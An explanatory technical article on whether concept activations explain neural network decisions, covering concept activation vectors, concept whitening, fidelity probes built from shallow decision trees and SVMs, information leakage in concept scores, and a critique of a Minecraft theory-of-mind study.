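# Testing whether concept activations explain a model's decisions with shallow decision trees and support vector machines

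## Concept activations, simple classifiers and fidelity

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in terms that people already use, such as "wheel", "striped" or "victim in view", whereas other methods point to individual pixels or neurons. To check whether a set of concepts accounts for a network's decisions, researchers can score each input on those concepts and train a simple classifier to predict the network's output from the scores alone. The classifier is usually a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes/no tests on single concepts) or a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the boundary with the widest margin. If its predictions match the network's on most inputs, researchers usually take this to mean that the concepts capture the decision process.

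Researchers have long used readable models, called surrogates, to imitate opaque ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early methods for extracting trees or rules from neural networks. The concept-based version uses concepts as the surrogate's inputs, so a branch of the tree tests whether a wheel is present rather than whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.3.

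### From activations to a concept direction

Each layer of a trained network produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. For a network with n input values and a layer l with m units, a function f_l maps each picture from n-dimensional space to a point in m-dimensional space. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 1,049,600 in the last layer of the more recent EVA-02-L/14. A person can't interpret such a list by reading it, and a single entry may respond to several unrelated things.

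The method that most later work builds on comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst picks a concept and defines it by examples, say photographs of striped objects, together with a second set of random photographs. Both sets go through the network, and the analyst records their activations at layer l. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two clouds of points apart by placing a flat boundary between them. It computes

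v · f_l(x) + b

and assigns x to the concept when the result is positive. The vector v stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the striped examples. This is the concept direction.

The method doesn't change the model being explained, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the model learned. The method can also work with little data. For the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and the method still identified "arms" as the most important of the concepts they tried.

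The linear classifier in this step is usually an SVM. It only finds the direction, and is separate from any SVM used later to predict the model's output. Schmalwasser and colleagues replace it by subtracting the mean activation of all examples from that of the concept examples, which gives similar directions up to 63.6 times faster.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will yield a direction v, so finding v does not show that the network has learned a concept. The evidence is how well the classifier separates examples it did not train on. Kim and colleagues measured this at each layer of image networks. Simple concepts such as colours separated well in every layer, while more abstract ones such as objects separated better in the higher layers. Poor separation is commonly taken to mean that the network has not learned the concept, which assumes that networks encode concepts along straight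 lines. A linear classifier could miss a learned concept that lies along a curve in activation space.

Once v is fixed, an input's score is the dot product of its activations with v. In a toy layer with two activations and a "striped" direction of (0.6, 0.8), a picture with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with activations (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. Some methods instead use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores how large the activations are. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by cosine against a direction for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes. Other methods record only a yes or no, depending on which side of the boundary the picture falls.

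### Two meanings of "concept activation vector"

Kim and colleagues called v a concept activation vector (CAV), and others adopted the name. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) trained a network to infer what players in a Minecraft rescue game intended to do next. They use the same term differently, for the list [a_1 … a_k] of scores that one input receives on k concepts.

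A concept direction has one entry per activation in the layer, while an input's concept activations are a list of scores with one entry per concept. With ten concepts at the ResNet50 layer mentioned above, there are ten directions of 100,352 numbers each, and every picture gets a list of ten scores. When Oguntola and colleagues write that they predict the model's output from concept activation vectors alone, they mean these lists of scores. A classifier could not tell inputs apart from the directions, which are the same for every input.

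### The test in four steps

*Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) describes a simple version of the procedure for convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that classify images. Its general form is as follows.

1. Run each input through the explained model as far as the chosen layer, and compute its concept activations.
2. Let the model finish, and record the class that it outputs.
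3. Fit a simple classifier, the fidelity probe, that takes the concept activations as input and has the recorded output as its target.
4. On inputs that the probe did not train on, count how often its prediction and the model's output coincide.

The share of matches in step 4 is the probe's fidelity. Writing a(x) for the concept activations of input x, M(x) for the class that the explained model outputs and t for the probe, fidelity over N held-out inputs is

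(1/N) × the number of inputs x with t(a(x)) = M(x).

Chyung and colleagues used yes/no concept scores and a decision tree. In their tree for a four-class task, "wheel" leads to "car", and "eyebrow" without "wheel" leads to "person".

The true label of the picture appears nowhere in this procedure. If the explained model mistakes a motorbike for a car, then the probe earns its point by predicting "car". Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, keep the two comparisons apart under the names fidelity (agreement with the model) and performance (agreement with the true labels), and the gap between them can be wide. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 held-out pictures correctly. A probe that copied it perfectly would have a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 80. A probe that got every true label right would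 have a fidelity of only 80, and would be the worse account of the network. (Completeness, a related score, measures how much of the model's own predictive performance concept activations can recover.)

A fidelity probe is easy to confuse with an ordinary probe, which is much more common. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines ordinary probing as using a classifier to predict some property of the input from a layer's raw activations. Its example is a probe that predicts parts of speech from the activations of a network that rates the sentiment of a text and never has to output parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of the information that activations contain. A fidelity probe instead predicts the model's own output from a handful of concept scores.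 The two techniques overlap in step 1, because the classifier that yields a concept direction is itself an ordinary probe, with the concept as the property. Any flaw in that probe therefore carries over to the fidelity test, which makes a further claim about the model's output.

### Present, sufficient, used

Someone who says that concepts "explain" a model may mean that the concepts are present in the activations, that they suffice to predict the output, or that the model uses them. Even in a very small example, one of these claims can be true while another is false. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a model that sorts pictures of animals purely by colour, black or white. The data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black.

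Suppose a model labels pictures of cats and dogs as "white" or "black" using only the animal's colour. An analyst tests the concept "cat" on 100 of these pictures: 45 white cats, 5 black cats, 45 black dogs and 5 white dogs. A decision tree whose only input is a correct "cat" score will learn to predict "white" for cats and "black" for dogs. It will agree with the model on 90 pictures, even though species plays no part in the model's decisions. If the analyst had also included the concept "white", the tree would have used colour instead and agreed on all 100. But the analyst can't tell from a score of 90 alone that a better concept is missing.

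The evidence that the layer encodes "cat" is also weaker than it looks. If the layer encoded only colour, a "cat" direction fitted on these pictures could still separate cats from dogs 90 per cent of the time, because colour and species are correlated in them. To show that the layer encodes "cat" itself, the analyst needs example sets in which colour and species vary independently.

Changing one thing in the input while holding the rest fixed shows whether the model uses it. Recolouring a white cat black changes the model's answer, while replacing the cat with a white dog does not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make intervention a general principle for research on the insides of networks. They distinguish information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses, and recommend removing or changing the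 information to see whether the later computation changes as expected. They add that a successful intervention does not establish what role the altered component plays.

There is experimental evidence that a network's activations can contain information the network doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example from trials where a language model answered incorrectly. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. Presence is still some evidence of use. *Probing Classifiers* also cites work by Lovering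 and colleagues, who found that the more easily a property can be extracted from the representations, the more a model's predictions tend to be consistent with it.

Yeh and colleagues call a set of concepts sufficient if some function of their scores recovers the model's output, which is a stricter standard than predicting the output fairly well. If no function does, the model must be relying on information that the concepts miss. Removing a single concept can make a sufficient set insufficient. In their example, a model takes m independent coin flips as input and outputs whether the number of heads is odd. All m flips together determine the output, but if any one is removed, the rest predict it no better than chance, even though the model uses all of them.

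A high fidelity score is direct evidence that the concept activations are sufficient to predict the model's outputs, at least approximately and on data like the test inputs. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that the model performs, so faithfulness depends on whether the model uses the concepts. Papers don't always keep fidelity and faithfulness separate. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) defines faithfulness as reflecting the model's computation, but measures it by how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs, which is fidelity. The colour-sorting model shows the risk of inferring faithfulness from fidelity.

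### Why the classifier stays simple

A more powerful classifier would nearly always agree more closely with the explained model than a shallow tree or SVM would. The best reason to prefer the simpler classifiers is that a powerful one could reach high agreement by relearning the model's computation. In the extreme case, the analyst supplies as many independent concept directions as the layer has activations, so the concept scores determine the activations exactly, whatever the directions are called. A neural network trained on those scores could in principle relearn all the remaining layers and agree with the model perfectly, without showing anything about the concepts.

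For Kumar and Ahuja, the surrogate stands for the mental work a person must do to get from the concepts to the prediction. If that step takes a complicated function, the explanation still leaves the reader unable to see how the concepts lead to the prediction. Oguntola and colleagues likewise chose a tree and an SVM over a complex model, and used the accuracy of these simple classifiers as a proxy for the quality of the concept activations. A tree's complexity is easy to measure by counting its leaves, which can double in number with each extra level. Five levels allow up to 32 leaves, which a person can check in a few minutes, and ten allow up to 1,024. An SVM's boundary may be a simple weighted sum of concept scores, but Mutahar and Miller point out that numerical weights can be hard to interpret, whereas a tree also shows how concepts interact.

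A high score from a flexible classifier may also reflect the classifier's capacity more than the contents of the layer. In a study of ordinary probing that Belinkov reviews, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomised labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes tended to show a much larger gap.

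Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov also describes, reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, since a weak probe will miss some of it. That seems right for testing whether information is present, and it also applies to sufficiency, which by definition allows any function of the scores. The disagreement mostly disappears once the question is clear, because a strong classifier is suited to testing whether the concepts contain enough information, and a weak one to finding a rule that a person can follow.

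With a weak classifier, a low fidelity score can mean either that the concepts don't explain the model's output or that the classifier is too simple to capture how they do. In the coin-flip model, a decision tree has to test all m flips along every path before it can do better than guessing. With six flips and a limit of five levels, its fidelity stays at 50 per cent, even though the six concepts completely determine the output and the model uses all of them.

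## The Minecraft study that used a tree and an SVM as the test

The rescue-game study by Oguntola and colleagues illustrates the fidelity test well because they stated what they took a high score to mean. They presented it in August 2021 at RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on human-robot interaction. They wanted to build a system with a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. They objected that most deep networks that model other agents are hard to interpret and capture only outward behaviour. That may limit how well such a network can assist a person or detect the person's false beliefs.

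The study used 75 trajectories of people playing a search and rescue task in the video game Minecraft. The network infers whether a player next intends to go to a critical victim, a non-critical victim, or an opening such as a doorway. Its input is a "belief state", an estimate of what the player believes about the surroundings. An encoder compresses this input into a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and a decoder turns the result into a prediction. The bottleneck contains the named concepts, such as whether a non-critical victim is in view.

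### Concept whitening, step by step

Kim and colleagues look for concept directions in a trained network. Oguntola and colleagues instead built the concepts into the network using concept whitening, a method from Chen, Bei and Rudin's *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). Concept whitening changes one layer during training so that chosen axes of that layer's activation space represent named concepts.

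Chen and colleagues doubted that directions in an ordinary network separate concepts. If all the activations lie far from the origin, the directions towards any two concepts are nearly the same. A long, thin cloud of activations causes a similar problem even when it is centred on the origin. In a standard ResNet18 image network, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 between examples of different concepts, where 0 would mean that the concepts are at right angles. With concept whitening, the average fell to 0.05.

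For an input with activations z, the layer works as follows.

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean, μ.
2. Multiply by a matrix W that gives every new activation a variance of 1 and removes the correlation between any two of them. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations, W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix Q, chosen so that examples of concept j score as high as possible, on average, along axis j.

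The output is Qᵀ W (z − μ). The third step is possible because whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, so the analyst can choose a rotation that lines up the axes with concepts. Q has d axes, one for each dimension of the layer, but only the first k are matched to concepts. The other axes end up in whatever directions the rotation gives them.

Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. One valid W then has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. An input with activations (13, 13) becomes (3, 3) after centring and (1, 1) after whitening. If the examples of "victim in view" lie on average in the direction (0.8, 0.6), the rotation makes that direction the first axis, and the input's concept activation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. Its score on the unnamed second axis is 0.2.

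Most training steps improve the network's predictions while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the procedure adjusts only the rotation, using sets of examples for each concept. These sets can come from a separate collection, so the main data need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues put whitening layers into image networks already trained to classify scenes, trained each for one more pass over the data, and found accuracy within one percentage point of the original. ResNet50's accuracy went from 54.7 to 54.9 per cent.

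An axis named after a concept can measure something cruder. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of ResNet18, the pictures with the highest scores on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. In the sixteenth layer, the top pictures shared the concept's meaning. The rotation finds the best available match for the examples, and in an early layer that may be a colour scheme. Something similar could happen in the Minecraft network, because its belief state includes neither the mission timer nor the experimental condition that determined what each player knew. An axis named after either could only pick up indirect traces of it in the scene.

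### The scores and the missing details

After training the network, Oguntola and colleagues fitted two fidelity probes, a decision tree and an SVM, to its concept activations. The tree predicted the network's output with 93.0 per cent accuracy and the SVM with 92.0 per cent. The researchers used these accuracies as a proxy for the quality of the concept activations.

The paper doesn't report the share of outputs in each of the three classes, the tree's depth, the SVM's kernel, how the probe data were split, or any baseline. A reader would need these details to judge the numbers.

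The class shares matter because the errors could all fall in one class. If the network predicted "critical victim" 7 per cent of the time, a probe could miss all of those cases and still score 93 per cent. Scores that correct for class shares guard against this. Without the tree's depth, nobody can tell whether a person could read it. Oguntola and colleagues also held out 15 of the 75 trajectories (20 per cent) to measure how well the network inferred intentions, but they don't say whether the probes used the same split. Moments a second apart in the same trajectory look nearly alike, so if some went into the probe's training data and others into its test data, the probe could score well partly by recognising near-copies.

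A baseline would have been easy to add. If the whitened layer has unnamed axes left over, fitting the same tree to k of them would show how much of the 93.0 depends on the alignment with concepts. The paper shows average concept activations, but only as charts, and averages don't help much here. A tree splits inputs at a threshold, so its success depends on how widely individual inputs scatter around the average.

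Even with all these details, accuracy would be an odd measure of the quality of concept activations, because it can't show that an axis represents the concept it's named after. If the analyst swapped the names of two axes, both probes would be exactly as accurate as before.

The SVM's accuracy also doesn't show whether each axis represents a single concept. With a straight boundary or any of the usual kernels, an SVM depends only on dot products and distances between inputs, and rotating the k concept axes among themselves changes neither. It would reach the same 92.0 per cent if such a rotation had blended several concepts into each axis. The tree tests one axis at a time, so blended axes would normally lower its accuracy. Its 93.0 per cent is therefore more informative, and because the tree did about as well as the SVM, the result is mild evidence that single axes carry useful distinctions.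 The strength of that evidence depends on the tree's unreported depth, since a deep tree can imitate a slanted boundary with many small steps.

### Concepts that nearly restate the output

The network can predict that the player intends to go to a non-critical victim, and one of the concepts is that a non-critical victim is in view. In a rescue task, these will often go together. Someone who had never seen the network could guess a good rule: predict "critical victim" if a critical victim is in view, "non-critical victim" if only a non-critical victim is in view, and "opening" otherwise.

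An example with invented numbers shows how often this rule might agree with the network. Of 100 moments from the game, 55 have no victim in view, and the network predicts "opening" in 54 of them. Another 30 have only non-critical victims in view, and the network predicts "non-critical victim" in 27. The remaining 15 have a critical victim in view, and the network predicts "critical victim" in 12. With only two tests, the rule agrees with the network 93 times out of 100, the same as the tree's published score. Any other concepts on the list could be noise without lowering the result, provided the tree ignored them.

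The rule can still be a good explanation. Players in a rescue game probably do head for the victims they can see, so it would be reasonable for a network to learn this. The concept isn't strictly circular either, because "in view" describes the scene while the output describes what a person means to do. A fully circular concept would be "the network is about to predict an opening", which would let a probe reach near-perfect fidelity without explaining anything. "Non-critical victim in view" falls somewhere between that and a concept like "wheel" in a tree that recognises cars.

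Oguntola and colleagues treat the score as a measure of the concept activations as a whole, but one or two concepts close to the output may account for nearly all of it. A reader would learn something about the network from the cases where the simple rule gives no clear answer or the wrong one, such as when both kinds of victim are in view, or when the network expects the player to walk past a visible victim. Agreement on those cases alone would be a much harder test than agreement on all cases.

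Another check is to drop the concepts that nearly restate the output and refit the tree. If fidelity falls sharply, the tree was relying on those concepts. If it stays high, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining concepts may carry some of the information the analyst meant to remove.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found this kind of spillover in a whitened network. The network classified handwritten digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is the number 1" and another with "is the number 2", and left "is the number 3" unaligned. They picked a training run that passed the checks Chen and colleagues had used to show that concepts were separate. A small neural network that received the output of only one axis could still predict any of the three concepts with over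 95 per cent accuracy.

Part of the reason is that whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, it has no correlation with its own square, yet the square shows whether the score was 0. The other part is that each axis in an image network produces a map of values, one for each region of the picture. The usual concept activation reduces this map to one number, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave their small network the full map. A tree that receives only one number per concept has far less information to use, so their 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of the leakage available to the Minecraft probes.

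Leakage does matter for interpreting the concepts in the main network, whose later layers can use the full maps. In the digit task, "1" and "2" matter equally to the correct answer, yet the final layer gave the axis for "1" a weight of 0.874 and the axis for "2" a weight of 0.056. The weights were therefore a badly misleading measure of importance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) still describes leakage as a known weakness of models that predict through concepts.

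### What reached the probe, and what went around it

Whitening and rotation lose no information unless one activation in the layer is an exact combination of others, in which case Σ has no inverse. In the worked example, anyone who knows W, Q and μ can recover the original activations (13, 13) from the scores 1.4 and 0.2, but the score of 1.4 alone fits infinitely many inputs. It therefore matters a great deal whether Oguntola and colleagues gave their probes all d axes or only the k with names. A tree with access to all d could test whichever unnamed axis best predicted the output, so its accuracy would reflect the whole layer rather than the named concepts.

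The study's notation favours the more favourable reading, that the probes received only the named axes, because the list [a_1 … a_k] has no entries for unnamed ones. If so, the result has some value, since a simple classifier could use a short list of scores to match the network's output about nine times in ten, on whatever data the study used.

The network still may not have used those scores to reach its output. According to the paper's appendix, some connections from the encoder to the decoder bypass the whitened bottleneck. Suppose the decoder took the victims' positions entirely from these connections. The encoder would still represent visible victims, the rotation would still find an axis for them, and a tree fitted to that axis would still agree with the output, because both come from the same scene. The probes could therefore score 93.0 and 92.0 per cent even if the concept layer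 had no effect on the output.

Two years later, Zabounidis, Oguntola, Sycara and colleagues (2023) took up this problem in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. They studied networks with a layer of concepts and a second channel, the residual, for information that the concepts miss. The residual may also encode the concepts, and the later layers can then rely on that copy. They noted that it was unclear how far Chen and colleagues' method had disentangled concepts.

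Zabounidis and colleagues proposed testing such networks by intervention. One test replaces an input's concept scores with those of another randomly chosen input and leaves the residual alone. If the concepts contain everything the task requires and the network relies on them, its accuracy should fall to nearly chance. If the accuracy barely changes, the network is getting its information elsewhere. Another test replaces the residual and keeps the concepts. A network that relies on concepts containing everything the task requires should then remain about as accurate.

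The first of these would suit the Minecraft network well. An analyst could take a moment when a non-critical victim is in view, replace its concept activations with those from a moment when no victim is in view, leave the bypass untouched, and see whether the predicted intention changes. The result would be harder to interpret if the concept set left out something the task needs, since the network would then have a legitimate use for the bypass. But if the prediction never changed when the concepts were swapped, it would be hard to maintain that they explain it, whatever the tree's score.

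The bypass seems to matter in practice. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (2026), Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues found significant overlap between the concepts and the bypass in standard networks with such connections, in experiments on five datasets. When they trained networks to reduce the overlap, the networks relied on their concepts again, with no loss of predictive performance.

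## How concept activations are obtained and what they carry

The Minecraft network learned its concepts during training, through concept whitening. Usually the network is already trained, and the analyst has to extract concept scores from it. Extraction methods differ in what information they discard from the layer and in what they keep besides the named concept. Both differences affect how well a fidelity probe predicts the network's output, because the probe will use anything in the scores that helps.

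### Yes/no answers and graded scores

The simplest method is to train one classifier per concept on labelled examples and keep only its yes/no answers. Ten concepts then give at most 1,024 combinations of answers, however many activations the layer has. The answers don't record degree, so a picture filled by a wheel gets the same answer as one with a wheel just visible in a corner. Some answers are also wrong; Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of linear concept classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent.

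Projecting activations onto a concept direction gives a score that preserves how strongly the concept is present. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) list logistic regression as a common way to fit the direction, besides the linear SVM and the difference of means. With any of these methods, the scores are unaffected by changes in the activations that are orthogonal to all the concept directions. Ten directions in a layer of 512 activations leave at least 502 dimensions unmeasured. If the model's decision depends on one of those dimensions, the probe can capture that dependence only to the extent that the dimension varies with the scores.

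When a study uses one SVM to detect a concept and another as the fidelity probe, mistakes by the concept SVM corrupt the probe's input. The probe's own mistakes also lower fidelity, even if every concept score is right.

### Concepts found without labels

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, start from the activations instead of from a list of concepts. Their method, ICE, applies to layers that produce a list of non-negative activations for each region of a picture. It stacks these lists as the rows of a matrix V and looks for two smaller matrices, S and P, with no negative entries, such that

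V = SP + U

and the leftover U is as small as possible. Each row of P is a direction, and each row of S records how much of every direction one region contains. Averaging S over a picture's regions gives one score per direction. A person can then look at the highest-scoring pictures and name what they have in common.

Suppose that each region has three activations and that P contains the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A region with activations (2, 1, 3) gets the scores 2 and 1, which reconstruct it exactly. A region with activations (3, 2, 2) gets the same scores, because it differs from the first by (1, 1, −1), which is at right angles to both directions. That difference is stored in U, so a probe that receives only the scores can't use it.

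Zhang and colleagues measured how much this loss matters by feeding the rebuilt activations SP to the remaining layers and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. They compared the method with principal component analysis, which allows negative entries, and with clustering, which assigns each region to a single concept. On ResNet50 networks for everyday objects and for birds, principal component analysis preserved the predictions best. The non-negative method came close but fell behind as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 50, and clustering did worst. Their experiments with people suggested that the non-negative directions are easier to interpret. Because this test uses the network's own remaining layers, it measures how much information the scores retain, but not whether a shallow tree could use it.

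The concept names are the least reliable part of this method. Zhang and colleagues fitted their directions separately for each class, so a direction that people call "ear" may respond mainly to the ears of one breed of dog. A probe could then predict the breed from the "ear" score.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations, a, by way of a hidden layer h, which is usually much wider than the original:

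h = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the size of h, which keeps most entries of h at zero for any given input. These entries, called features, can serve as concept activations once someone has named them based on the inputs that activate them most. The probe cannot use information that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A feature that responds strongly to wheels may also respond weakly to something else, and a tree can split on the weak responses while the branch is still labeled "wheel". Because there are thousands of features, a tree may also find one that matches the output in the training data by chance.

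### Curved concept regions

A direction only works for a concept that increases along a straight line. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras with straight boundaries but has no straight boundary between striped and unstriped animals. This can happen if, for example, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of the four from the rest, but no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

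Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution is a concept SVM with a kernel, which allows a curved boundary. The part of activation space on the concept's side of the boundary is called the concept activation region. An input scores yes if its activation falls inside this region and no otherwise. A graded alternative is the input's average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones.

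They tested the regions on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. For each concept, they fitted the SVM to 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested it on 100 others. It detected concepts substantially more accurately than a linear classifier, especially in the later layers. They also compared the share of each class that fell inside a region with the share that showed the concept according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score, known as TCAV. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the share inside a region directly estimates how common a concept is, whereas the TCAV score is the share of a class's examples for which a small step along the concept direction raises the class's output.

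Curved regions work well for recovering a concept that a straight boundary would miss, but a flexible detector may assemble the concept from pieces that the network never combines. In the four-animal example, the "striped" region is the tiger cluster plus the zebra cluster. A probe that receives a positive "striped" label has in effect learned that the output is either "tiger" or "zebra", even if the network doesn't use stripes as a concept.

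### How a score carries more than its name

Leakage is information about the output that concept scores carry beyond the meaning of the named concepts. Suppose a concept classifier gives cars a "wheel" score of about 0.97 and buses about 0.93. Both scores mean that a wheel is present, but a decision tree can separate the two classes perfectly by testing whether the score exceeds 0.95. Someone reading the tree would think it distinguishes cars from buses by whether they have wheels, although every picture has them.

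The scores differ because they depend on how far the input lies from the classifier's boundary. If d is that distance, suitably scaled, the usual conversion to a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A score of 0.93 corresponds to a d of about 2.6, and 0.97 to about 3.5. Anything that places cars further from the boundary than buses, such as the shape of the bodywork or the background, will affect the "wheel" score.

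Mahinpei and colleagues, who found information about one concept on another's axis in whitened networks, also showed leakage in ordinary concept scores. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was "no" for every remaining picture, so the correct answers contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the two scores, still predicted odd or even with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the pictures, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

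The first network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it was not optimized to encode the answer. The result is therefore relevant to fidelity tests, where analysts also fit concept directions without looking at the output.

In another of their experiments, the true values of three concepts predicted a label with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 per cent for the predicted scores. Squeezing the scores into the range 0 to 1 lowered their accuracy to 89.5 per cent. The concepts and data were the same, so part of the accuracy depended on the choice of scale for the scores.

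Leakage can be more severe when a network learns the concepts and the task together. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes/no concepts, whose answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They limited the network to scores for two of the concepts. It still ranked positive cases above negative ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.999, where 0.5 is chance), while a network given the true values of the same two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the two scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

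These figures all measure leakage about the correct label. Leakage about the model's own output could well be greater, because a trained network's later layers tend to separate its output classes. Almost any direction in such a layer will then give the classes somewhat different scores.

### Attempts to measure leakage

Recent measures compare the information in learned concept scores with the information in the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the task, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about the other concepts. They measure both with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable tells you nothing about the other.

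*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies measures of this kind to four types of concept bottleneck models, which are networks that predict named concepts as a step towards their output. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| CBM (the standard design) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
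| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The ECBM's leakage score is near zero because the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't show whether the concepts explain the output. Each model was run only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated leakage using a classifier and found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They validated their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked.

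*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score that would be easier to adapt to a fidelity test. The method ranks concepts from weakest to strongest by how their true values correlate with the label. As it adds concepts in that order, it compares how well the learned concept scores and the true values predict the label, then averages the gaps where the learned scores predict better. The paper warns that even accurate concepts can leak. In its example, a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

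In a fidelity test, the analyst could check for leakage by training one tree on the concept scores and another on human labels for the same concepts, both to predict the model's output. If the first tree agrees with the model more often, its advantage comes from information in the scores beyond whether each concept is present. This check requires concept labels for the test inputs. It can also miss leakage, because errors in the scores may lower the first tree's fidelity by as much as leakage raises it.

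### One name, many directions

The direction behind a score depends partly on the random examples used to fit it. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the direction's variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Going from 30 to 300 examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. They tested this on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text. For each N between 10 and 300, they fitted 50 directions to different random samples and measured how much the directions varied. An input's projection onto the direction is a weighted sum of the direction's entries, so the projection's variance should shrink at the same rate.

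In most settings, the variance of TCAV scores stayed about the same as N grew, even though the concept directions became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is near zero. The score depends only on whether each input's sensitivity is positive, so a tiny change in the direction can change how these inputs are counted. Yes/no concept activations are similarly unstable near their threshold.

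A larger random sample makes a concept's direction more stable, but the direction still depends on the kind of pictures sampled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted directions for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, using two labelled picture datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The directions detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.920 for ADE20k and 0.881 for Pascal. Yet the mean cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only 0.087. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.267, while the pair for "rock" had a slightly negative similarity of −0.024.

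This is strong evidence that the direction isn't a fixed property of the network, but weaker evidence that the scores would differ. If two activations are always equal, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every input identical scores even though they are at right angles. To find out whether the choice of collection affects a fidelity probe, an analyst should compute both sets of scores on the same inputs and compare them.

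Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that changing the image collection changed the explanation even when no concept direction was fitted. They trained a weighted sum of human concept labels to predict the scene network's output. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the explanation with Pascal included "dog". Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

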